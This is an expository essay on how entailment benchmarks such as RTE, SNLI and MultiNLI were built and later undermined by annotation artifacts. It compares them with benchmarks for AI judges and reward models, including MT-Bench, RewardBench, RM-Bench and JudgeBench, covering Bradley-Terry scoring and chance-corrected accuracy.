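# What the history of entailment benchmarks suggests about benchmarks for AI judges

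## What entailment benchmarks and judge benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to compare models. In an entailment benchmark, each item is a pair of sentences, and the model must determine whether the second follows from the first. In a judge benchmark, each item is a request with two or more responses, and the model must pick the best one. Entailment benchmarks were a main test of language understanding from 2005 to about 2020. Judge benchmarks date from about 2023, when developers were starting to use language models to grade other models' output.

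According to *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), entailment tests were based on the idea that entailment and contradiction are central to meaning, so a model that handles them well probably understands language well. The developers of influential models such as BERT and T5 pointed to entailment scores as evidence of progress. Then scores on the popular test sets began to level off, researchers found that models had picked up clues in the data, and harder sets took over. By 2024, only one release paper for a large language model, GPT-3's, had reported an entailment score. Whether the same will happen to judge benchmarks depends first on how similar the two kinds of test are.

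### One example of each task

In an entailment task, also called natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise, which it must take as given, and labels a hypothesis as entailed by the premise, contradicted by it, or neutral (neither). The instructions for the crowd workers who wrote the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) used the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field" (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*).

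- Entailed: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradicted: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors, so the first hypothesis must be true. The second might be true, but the premise doesn't establish that the dogs are puppies or that they are after a stick. The third is false because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. The workers could draw on whatever they knew about the world, so these judgments are not formal logic.

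The third label also depends on assuming that both sentences are about the same dogs. Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but the pair is neutral if they describe different boats. Annotators can't solve this by always assuming a single event or by never assuming one. If they always do, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts one about having a sandwich for lunch. If they never do, almost the only contradictions left involve broad universal statements. SNLI makes both sentences captions for one photograph, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

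The judging task looks different. Its usual item is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The chosen answer works through the angles and concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. A rejected answer states that 80° is more than 90° and concludes that the triangle is obtuse. An automated judge, meaning any model that grades or ranks other models' answers, gets the item right if it puts the chosen answer above the rejected one.

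### How a judge reaches a verdict

A prompted judge is a general language model that a developer asks, in ordinary words, which answer is better. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, writes this as R = P_θ(X, C), where the verdict R depends on the texts X, the context C (such as instructions and criteria) and the model's parameters θ, which stay fixed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways of asking. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and gives it a mark. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a worked solution. On ten maths questions, each tested with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a worked solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

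AI judges often give reasons for their verdicts. In one comparison of two replies about how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life, GPT-4 wrote that the first was repetitive and lacked clear examples, while the second gave three (interest rates, inflation and employment) and was therefore more helpful. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. With this procedure, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

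A reward model is a narrower tool, a copy of a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number instead of words. Its developers train it on preference pairs. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark for these models. In each test, the model scores the prompt with the chosen answer, then separately scores the prompt with the rejected answer. The model is correct if the first score is higher.

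What ties the scores to preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The second form depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the human (or machine) choices in its data as probable as possible, by minimising the penalty log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) over the pairs. The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two.

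Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that a reward model can therefore approximate the true reward only up to an additive constant. The paper also contrasts the formula's use in public arenas with its use in reward modelling. In public arenas, where users vote between anonymous chatbots, a modest number of models are compared repeatedly, and the classical formula fits well. In reward modelling, comparisons are extremely sparse, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared. Even so, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the most common kind.

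Some recent judges fall between the two types. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 "decision models". Like prompted judges, these models take a question in words, but they return a probability for each option in one pass without writing any text.

### What people use judges for

The most visible use of AI judges is ranking models. A judge compares many models' answers to the same prompts, and the win rates become a leaderboard. Developers also use judges to filter training data. They sample several answers to each prompt, have a judge rank them, and train the next model on the best. Judges can also select answers while a model is in service, as in best-of-N sampling, where the system generates N answers and the user receives only the one with the highest score.

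Judges also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model's parameters shift towards answers that score well. A reward model outputs a score directly, but a prompted judge's verdicts have to be converted into one. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to do this. The judge receives a list of weighted criteria for the question and marks whether the answer meets each one. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, if the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first two gets a reward of 0.8.

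Fields differ in how they use AI judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 37 used judges only for evaluation, nine as part of a multi-agent system, and three for reinforcement learning. Medical research is probably more cautious than most fields, though. Lambert and colleagues place reward models at the centre of the process that produced ChatGPT and Claude. A judge's mistakes can carry over into the model it helps train, whereas an entailment model's mistakes mostly just lower its ranking.

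### Where the two tests match and where they differ

| | Entailment benchmark | Judge benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A premise and a hypothesis | A prompt and two answers, sometimes four |
| Verdict | Entailed, contradicted or neutral | Which answer is better |
| Accuracy from guessing | About a third | 50% with two answers, 25% with four |
| Source of the label | Agreement among annotators | A factual check, a policy or a rating |
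| Usual result | One accuracy figure | One accuracy figure |

Both kinds of benchmark give a model a short set of texts, compare its verdict with a label assigned beforehand, and summarize the results as a percentage. This discards much of the information in the verdicts. RewardBench, for example, counts a win whether the chosen answer scores slightly higher or ten points higher, although under the Bradley-Terry model those margins imply very different levels of confidence.

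Entailment and judge benchmarks differ most in what makes a label right. In SNLI's test set, five people label each pair, and any label with at least three votes becomes the answer. In judge benchmarks, some labels rest on facts that anyone can check, such as the size of an angle or whether a program contains a bug. Others rest on a policy. In RewardBench 2, the chosen answer to a request for instructions for a homemade tattoo gun is a refusal, which is right only if one accepts the benchmark's rules about what a model should decline. Still others come from ratings, including ratings by another language model. A judge benchmark's average score can therefore combine labels that are less open to dispute than SNLI's with others that are more so.

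### Correcting accuracy for chance

Because guessing earns different amounts on different tests, raw percentages do not compare well across them. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses on the rest. If guessing has accuracy c, the model's accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the chance-corrected score,

k = (a − c) / (1 − c),

which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect result.

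Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on SNLI without showing it the premise. It reached 67.0% accuracy, while always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. Corrected for that baseline, its score is 0.327 / 0.657, or 0.50, which is halfway from the baseline to perfect accuracy. On pairs of answers, where chance is 50%, the same 67% would be only a third of the way. The best current judges reach about 95% on such pairs, or nine tenths of the way (0.45 / 0.50). Subramanian measured 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, with extended reasoning, on JudgeBench's answer pairs.

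The correction can change how far apart two scores are. In Subramanian's tests, the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1% on JudgeBench and 76.2% on RewardBench 2, a gap of six points. But guessing is right less often on RewardBench 2, which offers four answers per prompt, so the corrected scores are 0.40 and 0.68.

The formula assumes that c is the highest accuracy a model can get without doing the task, and that 100% is attainable. The 67% classifier shows that c may be too low. For such cases, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) recommends a stricter baseline, the accuracy of a model that receives only the hypothesis. One of the stronger systems that Gururangan and colleagues retrained scored 86.5% on SNLI. That is 0.79 of the way to a perfect score from the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, but only 0.59 of the way from the hypothesis-only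 score. A score of 100% may also be unattainable. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on some older preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed so often. A judge that reached a 70% ceiling would have a corrected score of just 0.4.

### The argument from the entailment years

The case for expecting judge benchmarks to repeat the history of entailment benchmarks has three premises (in the logician's sense this time):

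1. Researchers make judge benchmarks much as they made entailment benchmarks.
2. That way of making them caused the later failures of the entailment benchmarks.
3. No difference between the two fields blocks the same outcome.

If all three hold, high accuracy on a judge benchmark will turn out to overstate how well judges judge.

Premise 1 is most plausible where someone writes text to fit a label fixed in advance. SNLI's workers wrote one sentence for each label. Similarly, some of the rejected answers in RewardBench 2 come from models told to insert subtle factual errors. Others are ordinary answers that a program or a person labeled afterwards, so they are less like SNLI's sentences.

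Premise 2 has fairly direct support, at least where clues are concerned. Gururangan and colleagues trace several of the giveaway patterns in SNLI to the way workers wrote hypotheses, and possibly to the dog example in the instructions, since "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses across the whole corpus. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* compares ten datasets. A hypothesis-only model beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them, with the largest relative gains where people were asked to write the hypotheses. The datasets differ in other respects too, so this is a correlation. It also doesn't explain every later failure. Scores might bunch near the top of any fixed test once models get good enough, even if the test was carefully written.

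Premise 3 is the hardest to establish, because it denies that any relevant difference exists. One possible difference is that language models now write much of the test material in place of hurried crowd workers, but that does not seem to help. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 72% of SNLI's own test items and 88% of those written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses revealed more about the correct labels than the crowd workers' did, though these were entailment items, not preference pairs.

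Checkable labels are a second candidate, and training is a third. Entailment models were trained on about 550,000 SNLI examples made in the same way as the test items, so they could learn any clue in the test beforehand. A prompted judge normally has no such training. The contrast is less clear for reward models. Lambert and colleagues name two that did well on older preference test sets after training on the matching training data.

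## How entailment benchmarks were built, 2005 to 2018

Training data on SNLI's scale was new in 2015. Earlier entailment benchmarks held a few hundred or a few thousand pairs, and their makers took much of the text from news stories and the output of existing programs. SNLI and its successor, MultiNLI, could be much larger because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses on request. Premise 2 of the argument above is that this method caused the later failures, so this section describes what the researchers did at each step and what problems they were trying to avoid.

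### The RTE challenges

The first Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge was a contest run by PASCAL, a European research network, that ended with a workshop in Southampton in April 2005. Its organisers explained the motivation in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006). People can express one meaning in many ways, so a question-answering program asked who painted "The Scream" must recognise the answer in a news story about the theft of "'The Scream' by Edvard Munch". A summarising program must detect that one sentence repeats another. Researchers in each area worked on this problem separately and judged their methods by the final application, which made the methods hard to compare. A shared entailment task was meant to let researchers compare them all directly.

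Annotators collected the pairs in seven settings, each modelled on an application. For question answering, they ran a question through an existing system, picked a passage it returned, and turned the question and the proposed answer into a statement. For example, "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and a passage about the Israeli prime minister's visit to Prague became the hypothesis "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister." For machine translation, they paired a program's translation with a human one. For paraphrasing, they applied rules a program had learned. One rule turned "The girl was found in Drummondville" into "Drummondville contains the girl", which counted as a false hypothesis. In some settings, such as reading comprehension, annotators wrote the hypothesis themselves.

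Whoever created a pair labelled it true or false, and a second annotator judged it without seeing where it came from. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Because true and false were equally common, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so the correction from the previous section yields (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which matches the agreement score Dagan and colleagues report. They discarded every pair the annotators disagreed on, and one organiser removed another 13% that looked controversial. Of roughly 2,000 pairs, 567 were left for development and 800 for testing. Three of the participating teams relabelled some or all of a set and agreed with the official answers 91 to 96% of the time. The filtering must explain part of this high agreement, since it had removed the pairs most likely to divide readers.

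Sixteen groups entered systems. Most systems scored between 50 and 60%, on a test where answering "true" every time scores 50%. With 800 items, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 800), or about 1.8 points, so a system needed roughly 53.5% to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level. Ten of the 28 runs listed in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) scored below that. The best runs that answered every item reached 58.6%. A program outside the contest, which measured only how many words the two texts shared, got 56.8%. Several entrants used logical provers, but these gave no consistent advantage.

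The word-overlap result is less surprising given how the annotators chose their pairs. They tried to stop overlap from predicting entailment but overcorrected, so that among pairs with very high overlap, false ones outnumbered true ones. Three teams noticed this, and it affected the design or performance of their systems. So even the first RTE set, which experts assembled and checked by hand, contained a pattern that came from the selection policy rather than from entailment.

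The series ran for eight rounds, the last in 2013. *The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge* (Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues) took most of its items from the outputs of actual systems to make them more realistic. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) added some longer texts. The first round had labelled a hypothesis "false" whether the text contradicted it or left it open. The third round tested a version that separated the two cases, and by the fifth, described in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues), a three-way task ran alongside the two-way one. SNLI later used the same three-way split.

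Scores rose in the third round, but the test may also have become easier. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) cites an analysis by Bill MacCartney, who ran one simple word-based model on all three sets. By that measure, the second set was about 4% easier than the first, and the third about 9% easier. Poliak also points out that the organisers wanted a common way to evaluate models that did other jobs, such as translation, but researchers mostly built models for the RTE test itself.

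### The dispute over what counts as entailment

In formal semantics, a text t entails a hypothesis h if h is true in every possible circumstance in which t is true. Dagan and colleagues used a looser definition, under which t entails h if a person reading t would typically infer that h is most likely true.

The two rules lead to different answers on some of the challenge's own examples. One text describes Yemen as "an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state", and the annotators accepted the hypothesis that Yemen's national language is Arabic. They also accepted "Two out of three Americans are fat" based on a sentence that attributes the figure to a government claim. A logician would reject both, because an Arab state could have another national language and a government's claim could be wrong.

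The Yemen example also shows that it is hard to say what a reader may assume, because the answer depends on the hypothesis. The guidelines allowed common knowledge, such as that companies have chief executives, and ruled out very specific facts, such as the price Yahoo paid for a rival. But a reader who already knows that Yemen's national language is Arabic doesn't need the text. Dagan and colleagues conclude that a reader may not assume this fact here, although someone could reasonably use it to infer "speaks Arabic" from "grew up in Yemen".

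Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected in 2005 that the challenge mixed several kinds of inference under one name. As Poliak summarises their position, the pairs called for entailments proper, two kinds of implicature, and knowledge of the world. A conventional implicature comes from a particular word, as when "even Sam passed" suggests that Sam was unlikely to pass. A conversational implicature comes from the expectation that speakers are being helpful, so "some of the students passed" suggests that some didn't. The three linguists preferred the term "textual inference", and thought a language system had to handle such inferences to have any claim to understanding, but that nobody could hold it responsible for knowing what goes on in the world.

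Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, also thought "entailment" was the wrong word, but he disagreed with the three linguists about what should replace the formal definition. In the abstract of a 2006 talk, *Robust Textual Inference*, he describes the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that requires. On this view, ordinary readers' judgement is the standard, and the researcher doesn't have to sort inferences into linguistic types first.

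Each side had a good point. If a label rests on a linguistic definition, researchers can trace a wrong answer to a specific weakness, such as trouble with implicatures. They can't do that when items mix linguistic and world knowledge, because a model may fail because it handles grammar poorly or because it lacks facts about Yemen. But the applications that motivated the challenge need plausible conclusions, and a search engine that returned only logically certain matches would miss most of what its users want. Manning's standard was also practical, since anyone who can read can supply the labels.

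The large datasets followed Manning's approach. Workers on both SNLI and MultiNLI were told to use "what you know about the world". Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, trace MultiNLI's definition back to the first RTE challenge and phrase the question as whether "a reasonable person" would infer that the hypothesis must be true. "Must be true" is stricter than "most likely true", but the reader still decides. No independent standard can therefore show that the majority of readers is wrong, and the same is true of judge benchmarks whose labels come from ratings.

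### FraCaS and SICK

The linguists' approach already had a benchmark, FraCaS, which a group of linguists wrote by hand between December 1993 and January 1996. It has about 350 items in nine classes, including quantifiers ("most", "few"), plurals, comparatives, ellipsis and references to time. Each item gives one or more premises and usually a question, to which the answer is yes, no or don't know. Because every item belongs to a class, the results show which kinds of inference a system gets wrong. But 350 items are too few to train a neural network, and a score for a single class is weak evidence of how a model would do on that kind of inference in general.

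SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) is a compromise between the two approaches. In *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) designed it for models that build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words, so they left out complications such as proper names. According to *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (2015), SICK was designed to bring out specific linguistic phenomena and remove the need for world knowledge, much as Zaenen and her co-authors would have wanted. The labels, however, came from crowd workers.

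Most of SICK's sentences came from editing existing ones in prescribed ways. This produced 4,500 training examples, more than hand-writing did. But Bowman and colleagues, arguing for a new corpus, note that the partly automatic process also left spurious patterns in the data.

### SNLI: three captions for every caption

Bowman and colleagues built SNLI to be large enough to train neural networks, and their results suggest that the small size of earlier datasets had been the obstacle. A network trained on SICK alone scored 71.3% on SICK's test set, and training it on SNLI first raised the score to 80.8%. The same method failed on the third RTE set, whose 800 training pairs were too few for the network to adapt to a different kind of text.

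Each item began with a premise, nearly always taken from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for 30,000 photographs. Crowd workers had written the captions for an earlier project. They describe scenes literally ("A soccer game with multiple males playing"), whereas people captioning their own photos tend to write things like "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula". Literal captions suited the task because they contain most of what a reader needs to judge a second description. They also eased the same-event problem from the previous section, since a dog in a caption is probably the only dog in the picture.

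The hypotheses came from about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers saw a caption but not its photo, so that the text alone would determine the label. The instructions asked for one alternative caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, and gave the dog example from the previous section as a guide. They also linked to a page of advice, which grew as problems came up. For instance, it gained a warning against reusing one sentence for many captions after a few workers had done so. There was no minimum length, and workers kept their sentences about as short as the task allowed. Counting punctuation marks as words, the average hypothesis has 8.3 words and the average premise has 14.1.

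To validate the labels, Bowman and colleagues then had four more workers label each of 56,951 pairs, about a tenth of the corpus. Some people in an early batch were guessing at random, so the researchers deleted that work and restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers. The writer's intended label counted as a fifth vote, and the majority answer became the gold label. All five votes agreed on 58% of the pairs. The majority label differed from the writer's on 6.8%, and no label got three votes on 2%. Pairs without a majority stayed in the corpus but were left out of the test.

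The full corpus has 570,152 pairs, including 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. Annotators validated every pair in those two sets, but fewer than one in ten training pairs. If the unchecked pairs resemble the checked ones, a vote would have changed or thrown out the labels of about 45,000 of them. That error rate is tolerable for training, and the test set has fewer errors.

Validation shows whether other people who read both sentences would choose the same label, though, not whether they needed to read both. A hypothesis that gives away its label would pass easily, and might even produce more agreement than a subtle one. This is probably why the high agreement figures didn't alert anyone to the clues that researchers found three years later.

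### MultiNLI: new premises, same procedure

By 2017, the best models were within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) attributed this to SNLI's use of image captions, which describe visible scenes and so rarely involve time, belief or possibility. Fewer than 1% of SNLI's development pairs contain a modal verb such as "should" or "might", and fewer than 1% contain a verb such as "know" or "believe". In MultiNLI, their successor to SNLI, the figures are 28% and 19%.

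The main change was in the premises, which come from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides, fiction, fundraising letters and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Five genres appear in the training data and the other five only in the development and test sets, so researchers can measure a model separately on familiar ("matched") and unfamiliar ("mismatched") genres. The corpus has about 433,000 pairs, of which 40,000 are for development and testing.

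Because the lines no longer described photographs, the instructions had to change too. Workers now wrote sentences that were definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect about "the situation or event in the line". The instructions had five versions for different genres, including a separate one for the 9/11 report because of its subject. In total, 387 workers contributed. As before, four people relabelled each development and test pair for validation. The researchers labelled 1% of these pairs themselves and paid a one-dollar bonus each time a worker's label matched theirs.

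Williams and colleagues expected annotators to disagree more about whether two abstract sentences described the same event, and were surprised when they did not. All five votes agreed on 58.2% of MultiNLI pairs, almost the same share as in SNLI. But MultiNLI was much harder for models. The team tested a system from *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), which was then roughly tied for the best result on SNLI. It scored 86.7% on SNLI when trained on SNLI, and 72.3% on MultiNLI's matched test set when trained on MultiNLI. On a scale where always choosing the most common label scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, those results are 0.80 and 0.56.

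On the mismatched genres, the same system scored 72.1%, only slightly lower. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the system had learned something general about language, because workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres under nearly the same instructions. The mismatched test changes where the premises come from but not how the hypotheses were written, so any habit the workers had would help a model equally on both halves. Williams and colleagues noticed that negation still went with contradiction more often than expected by chance, as it had in SNLI.

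### Why entailment, and why hypotheses written to order

The RTE organisers valued entailment because many applications needed it. The later datasets were built on the more ambitious idea that entailment tests understanding itself. Williams and colleagues add that entailment allows better experimental control than translation. A translation system has to understand a sentence and also produce a fluent one in another language, so a poor result could come from either step. An entailment model only has to choose one of three labels, so in their view the one hard problem left is representing what the sentences mean, including quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity.

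That argument assumes there is no easier route to the right label. If a model can pick the label from the wording of the hypothesis, the simple output becomes a weakness, because superficial cues can predict one of three labels much more easily than they can produce a fluent translation. The other common argument also has a gap. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* quotes MacCartney and Manning's remark that mastery of open-domain inference is a "necessary (if not sufficient)" condition for true understanding. If so, failing at inference rules out understanding, but a model could succeed and still not understand language. A high score on photo captions also falls short of mastery of open-domain inference.

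Cost strongly influenced the choice of method. The largest of the main benchmarks is more than a thousand times the size of the smallest, and size varies with who produced the hypotheses.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Source of the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| FraCaS (1996) | About 350 | Written by linguists |
| RTE-1 (2005) | 1,367 | Mostly adapted from application data by annotators |
| SICK (2014) | 4,500 for training | Existing sentences, edited by rule |
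| SNLI (2015) | 570,152 | Written by crowd workers for a given label |
| MultiNLI (2017) | About 433,000 | Written by crowd workers for a given label |

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues say the crowd method is simple to scale because it needs only a supply of sentences and people who can write. When they had professional annotators follow a version of the MultiNLI procedure, each prompt took three to four minutes and produced three pairs. At that speed, SNLI would have taken 9,500 to 12,700 hours of work, or about four or five hours for each of its 2,500 workers. The true figure was probably lower, because captions are quicker to read than the encyclopedia sentences used in that trial.

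Having workers write sentences to order also balanced the labels. Two sentences picked at random from a newspaper almost never entail or contradict each other, so anyone collecting natural pairs has to search for ones that do, as the RTE annotators did in clusters of stories about the same event. Workers who must write one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory sentence each time produce equal numbers of each kind, already labeled.

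Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues describe MultiNLI's design as informal, with no experimental research behind it. In 2020 they compared the standard procedure with four alternatives, collecting 8,500 training examples with each. In two of the alternatives, annotators edited a sentence they were given instead of writing one from scratch. Editing took about as long as writing, so it would have added little or nothing to the cost, and it weakened the link between individual words and labels. Editing the premise itself largely removed the association between negation and contradiction. None of the alternatives produced better training data for other language tasks, which was the use the researchers cared about most. But editing looks like the better choice for a test set, where clues in the wording do more damage.

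## How benchmarks for judges and reward models are built

SNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, but makers of judge benchmarks usually separate the writing from the labelling. They take prompts from users or older tests, have language models write the answers, and get the labels from voters, programs or other models. Premise 1 of the argument, that researchers make judge benchmarks much as they made entailment benchmarks, depends on how complete this separation is.

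The main benchmarks appeared between 2023 and 2025, and researchers still use them. *JudgeProfile* (2026), for example, tests recent models such as Kimi-K3 on JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

### Human votes on chatbot answers

Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions for MT-Bench, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Every question has a follow-up. After writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, for instance, a chatbot must rewrite it so that each sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training in conversation. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better, and GPT-4 judged the same kinds of pairs.

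On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong model could stand in for human raters, and the comparison became a standard justification for prompted judges.

The 85% figure excludes ties and GPT-4 verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped, which together make up about a third of the comparisons. Including them as ties lowers agreement to 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people. Guessing would give 33%. On the follow-up questions, people agreed with each other slightly more often (67%) than with GPT-4 (66%).

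The choice of models to compare also affects how often a judge agrees with people. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better, so the same judge would have scored higher on a set with more unevenly matched pairs.

The difference between 85% and 81% also doesn't show that GPT-4 judged better than the people did. Suppose each voter independently picks the majority's answer with probability p. Two voters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², but a judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a voter with probability p, which is higher whenever p is between 0.5 and 1. If two voters agree 81% of the time, p is about 0.89, so a judge that only followed the majority could agree with a voter about 89% of the time.

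A vote also records a preference, and people can prefer a wrong answer. One of Zheng and colleagues' examples of a GPT-4 mistake resembles an entailment item. Two chatbots were told that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and had to say whether the claim that bananas cost more than both was true, false or uncertain. Both answered "false". As the judge, GPT-4 described both answers as accurate and picked the clearer one, even though it answered "true" when given only the question.

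### Pairs assembled from older tests

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench largely from material that already existed. It has 2,985 pairs in four sections.

- **Chat** (358 pairs) mostly sets a strong model's answer against a weak model's, such as GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B. Other pairs come from MT-Bench, including some where GPT-4 had rated one answer 10 and the other 1.
- **Chat Hard** (456 pairs) comes mainly from LLMBar, a set that includes answers designed to fool prompted judges. A typical rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different request.
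- **Safety** (740 pairs) rewards refusing dangerous or offensive requests. In 250 of the pairs, though, the request only sounds dangerous, and the helpful answer is the right one.
- **Reasoning** (1,431 pairs) sets working code against code with a bug, in six programming languages, and human-written maths solutions against a model's incorrect ones.

People checked the pairs by hand, but many of the labels first came from how the pairs were made, with the stronger model's or the human's answer treated as the better one. In the maths pairs, a reward model could in principle score well just by distinguishing human writing from machine writing. Lambert and colleagues did control for length in 95 of the chat pairs by choosing two models whose answers had almost the same average length, 1,790 and 1,774 characters.

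The overall score averages the section scores, so a pair in the smaller chat section counts about four times as much as a reasoning pair. The average also includes a collection of older preference test sets, which has half the weight of a section.

### Keeping style apart from content

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, objected to pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's, because a reward model can then succeed by recognising the strong model's style. They had GPT-4o write almost all of both the correct and the rejected answers. For the chat section, they used a long prompt full of examples to get GPT-4o to put factual errors into its own correct answers. In one pair, the correct answer has Schrödinger's cat illustrating quantum superposition, and the rejected answer is identical except that it has "entanglement" instead.

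Annotators checked that each original response was correct and that the altered version contained the planted error. Most of the 519 chat prompts failed this check, leaving 129 or 183 (the paper gives both figures). For code and maths, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and unit tests or a known solution separated the right answers from the wrong ones, so no errors had to be planted.

Liu and colleagues then made three versions of every answer. The original was detailed and used Markdown formatting such as headings, bold text and bullet points. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a plain version, then summarised the plain version to make a concise one. Pairing each of the three chosen versions with each of the three rejected ones gives nine comparisons per prompt.

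| Chosen answer | Against concise | Against detailed | Against detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. A reward model that ignored content and always preferred more detail and formatting would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 0% on the hard ones and about 50% on the normal ones. Its average would be about 50%, the same as guessing, but the three separate scores would reveal its preference for detail and formatting.

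The versions don't match perfectly. Among the detailed plain-text chat answers, the rejected ones average 406 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the chosen ones 351, so lengths still differ somewhat even in the normal comparisons. In the part of the safety section that rewards refusals, the chosen and rejected answers again come from different sources, with GPT-4o writing the refusals and an uncensored version of Llama writing the harmful answers.

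RM-Bench kept RewardBench's broad mix of topics, but Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested only correctness in *JudgeBench*. They argue that a judge should look first at whether an answer follows the instruction, then at whether it is correct, and only then at style. For example, "Barcelona" is a better answer to "What is the capital of Spain?" than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. They also argue that human preference is a poor source of labels for hard maths or code, because crowd workers are short of time and can't mark it reliably.

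Their procedure starts with difficult questions that have known answers. GPT-4o answers each question several times. The researchers drop the question if the answers are all right or all wrong, and otherwise pair a right answer with a wrong one. They reason that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also have trouble telling its good answers from its bad ones. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on college-level knowledge in 14 subjects, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

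Using one model for both answers also limits differences in style. Correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561, so average length barely distinguishes them. A judge also can't favour its own writing over another model's, because both answers come from the same model.

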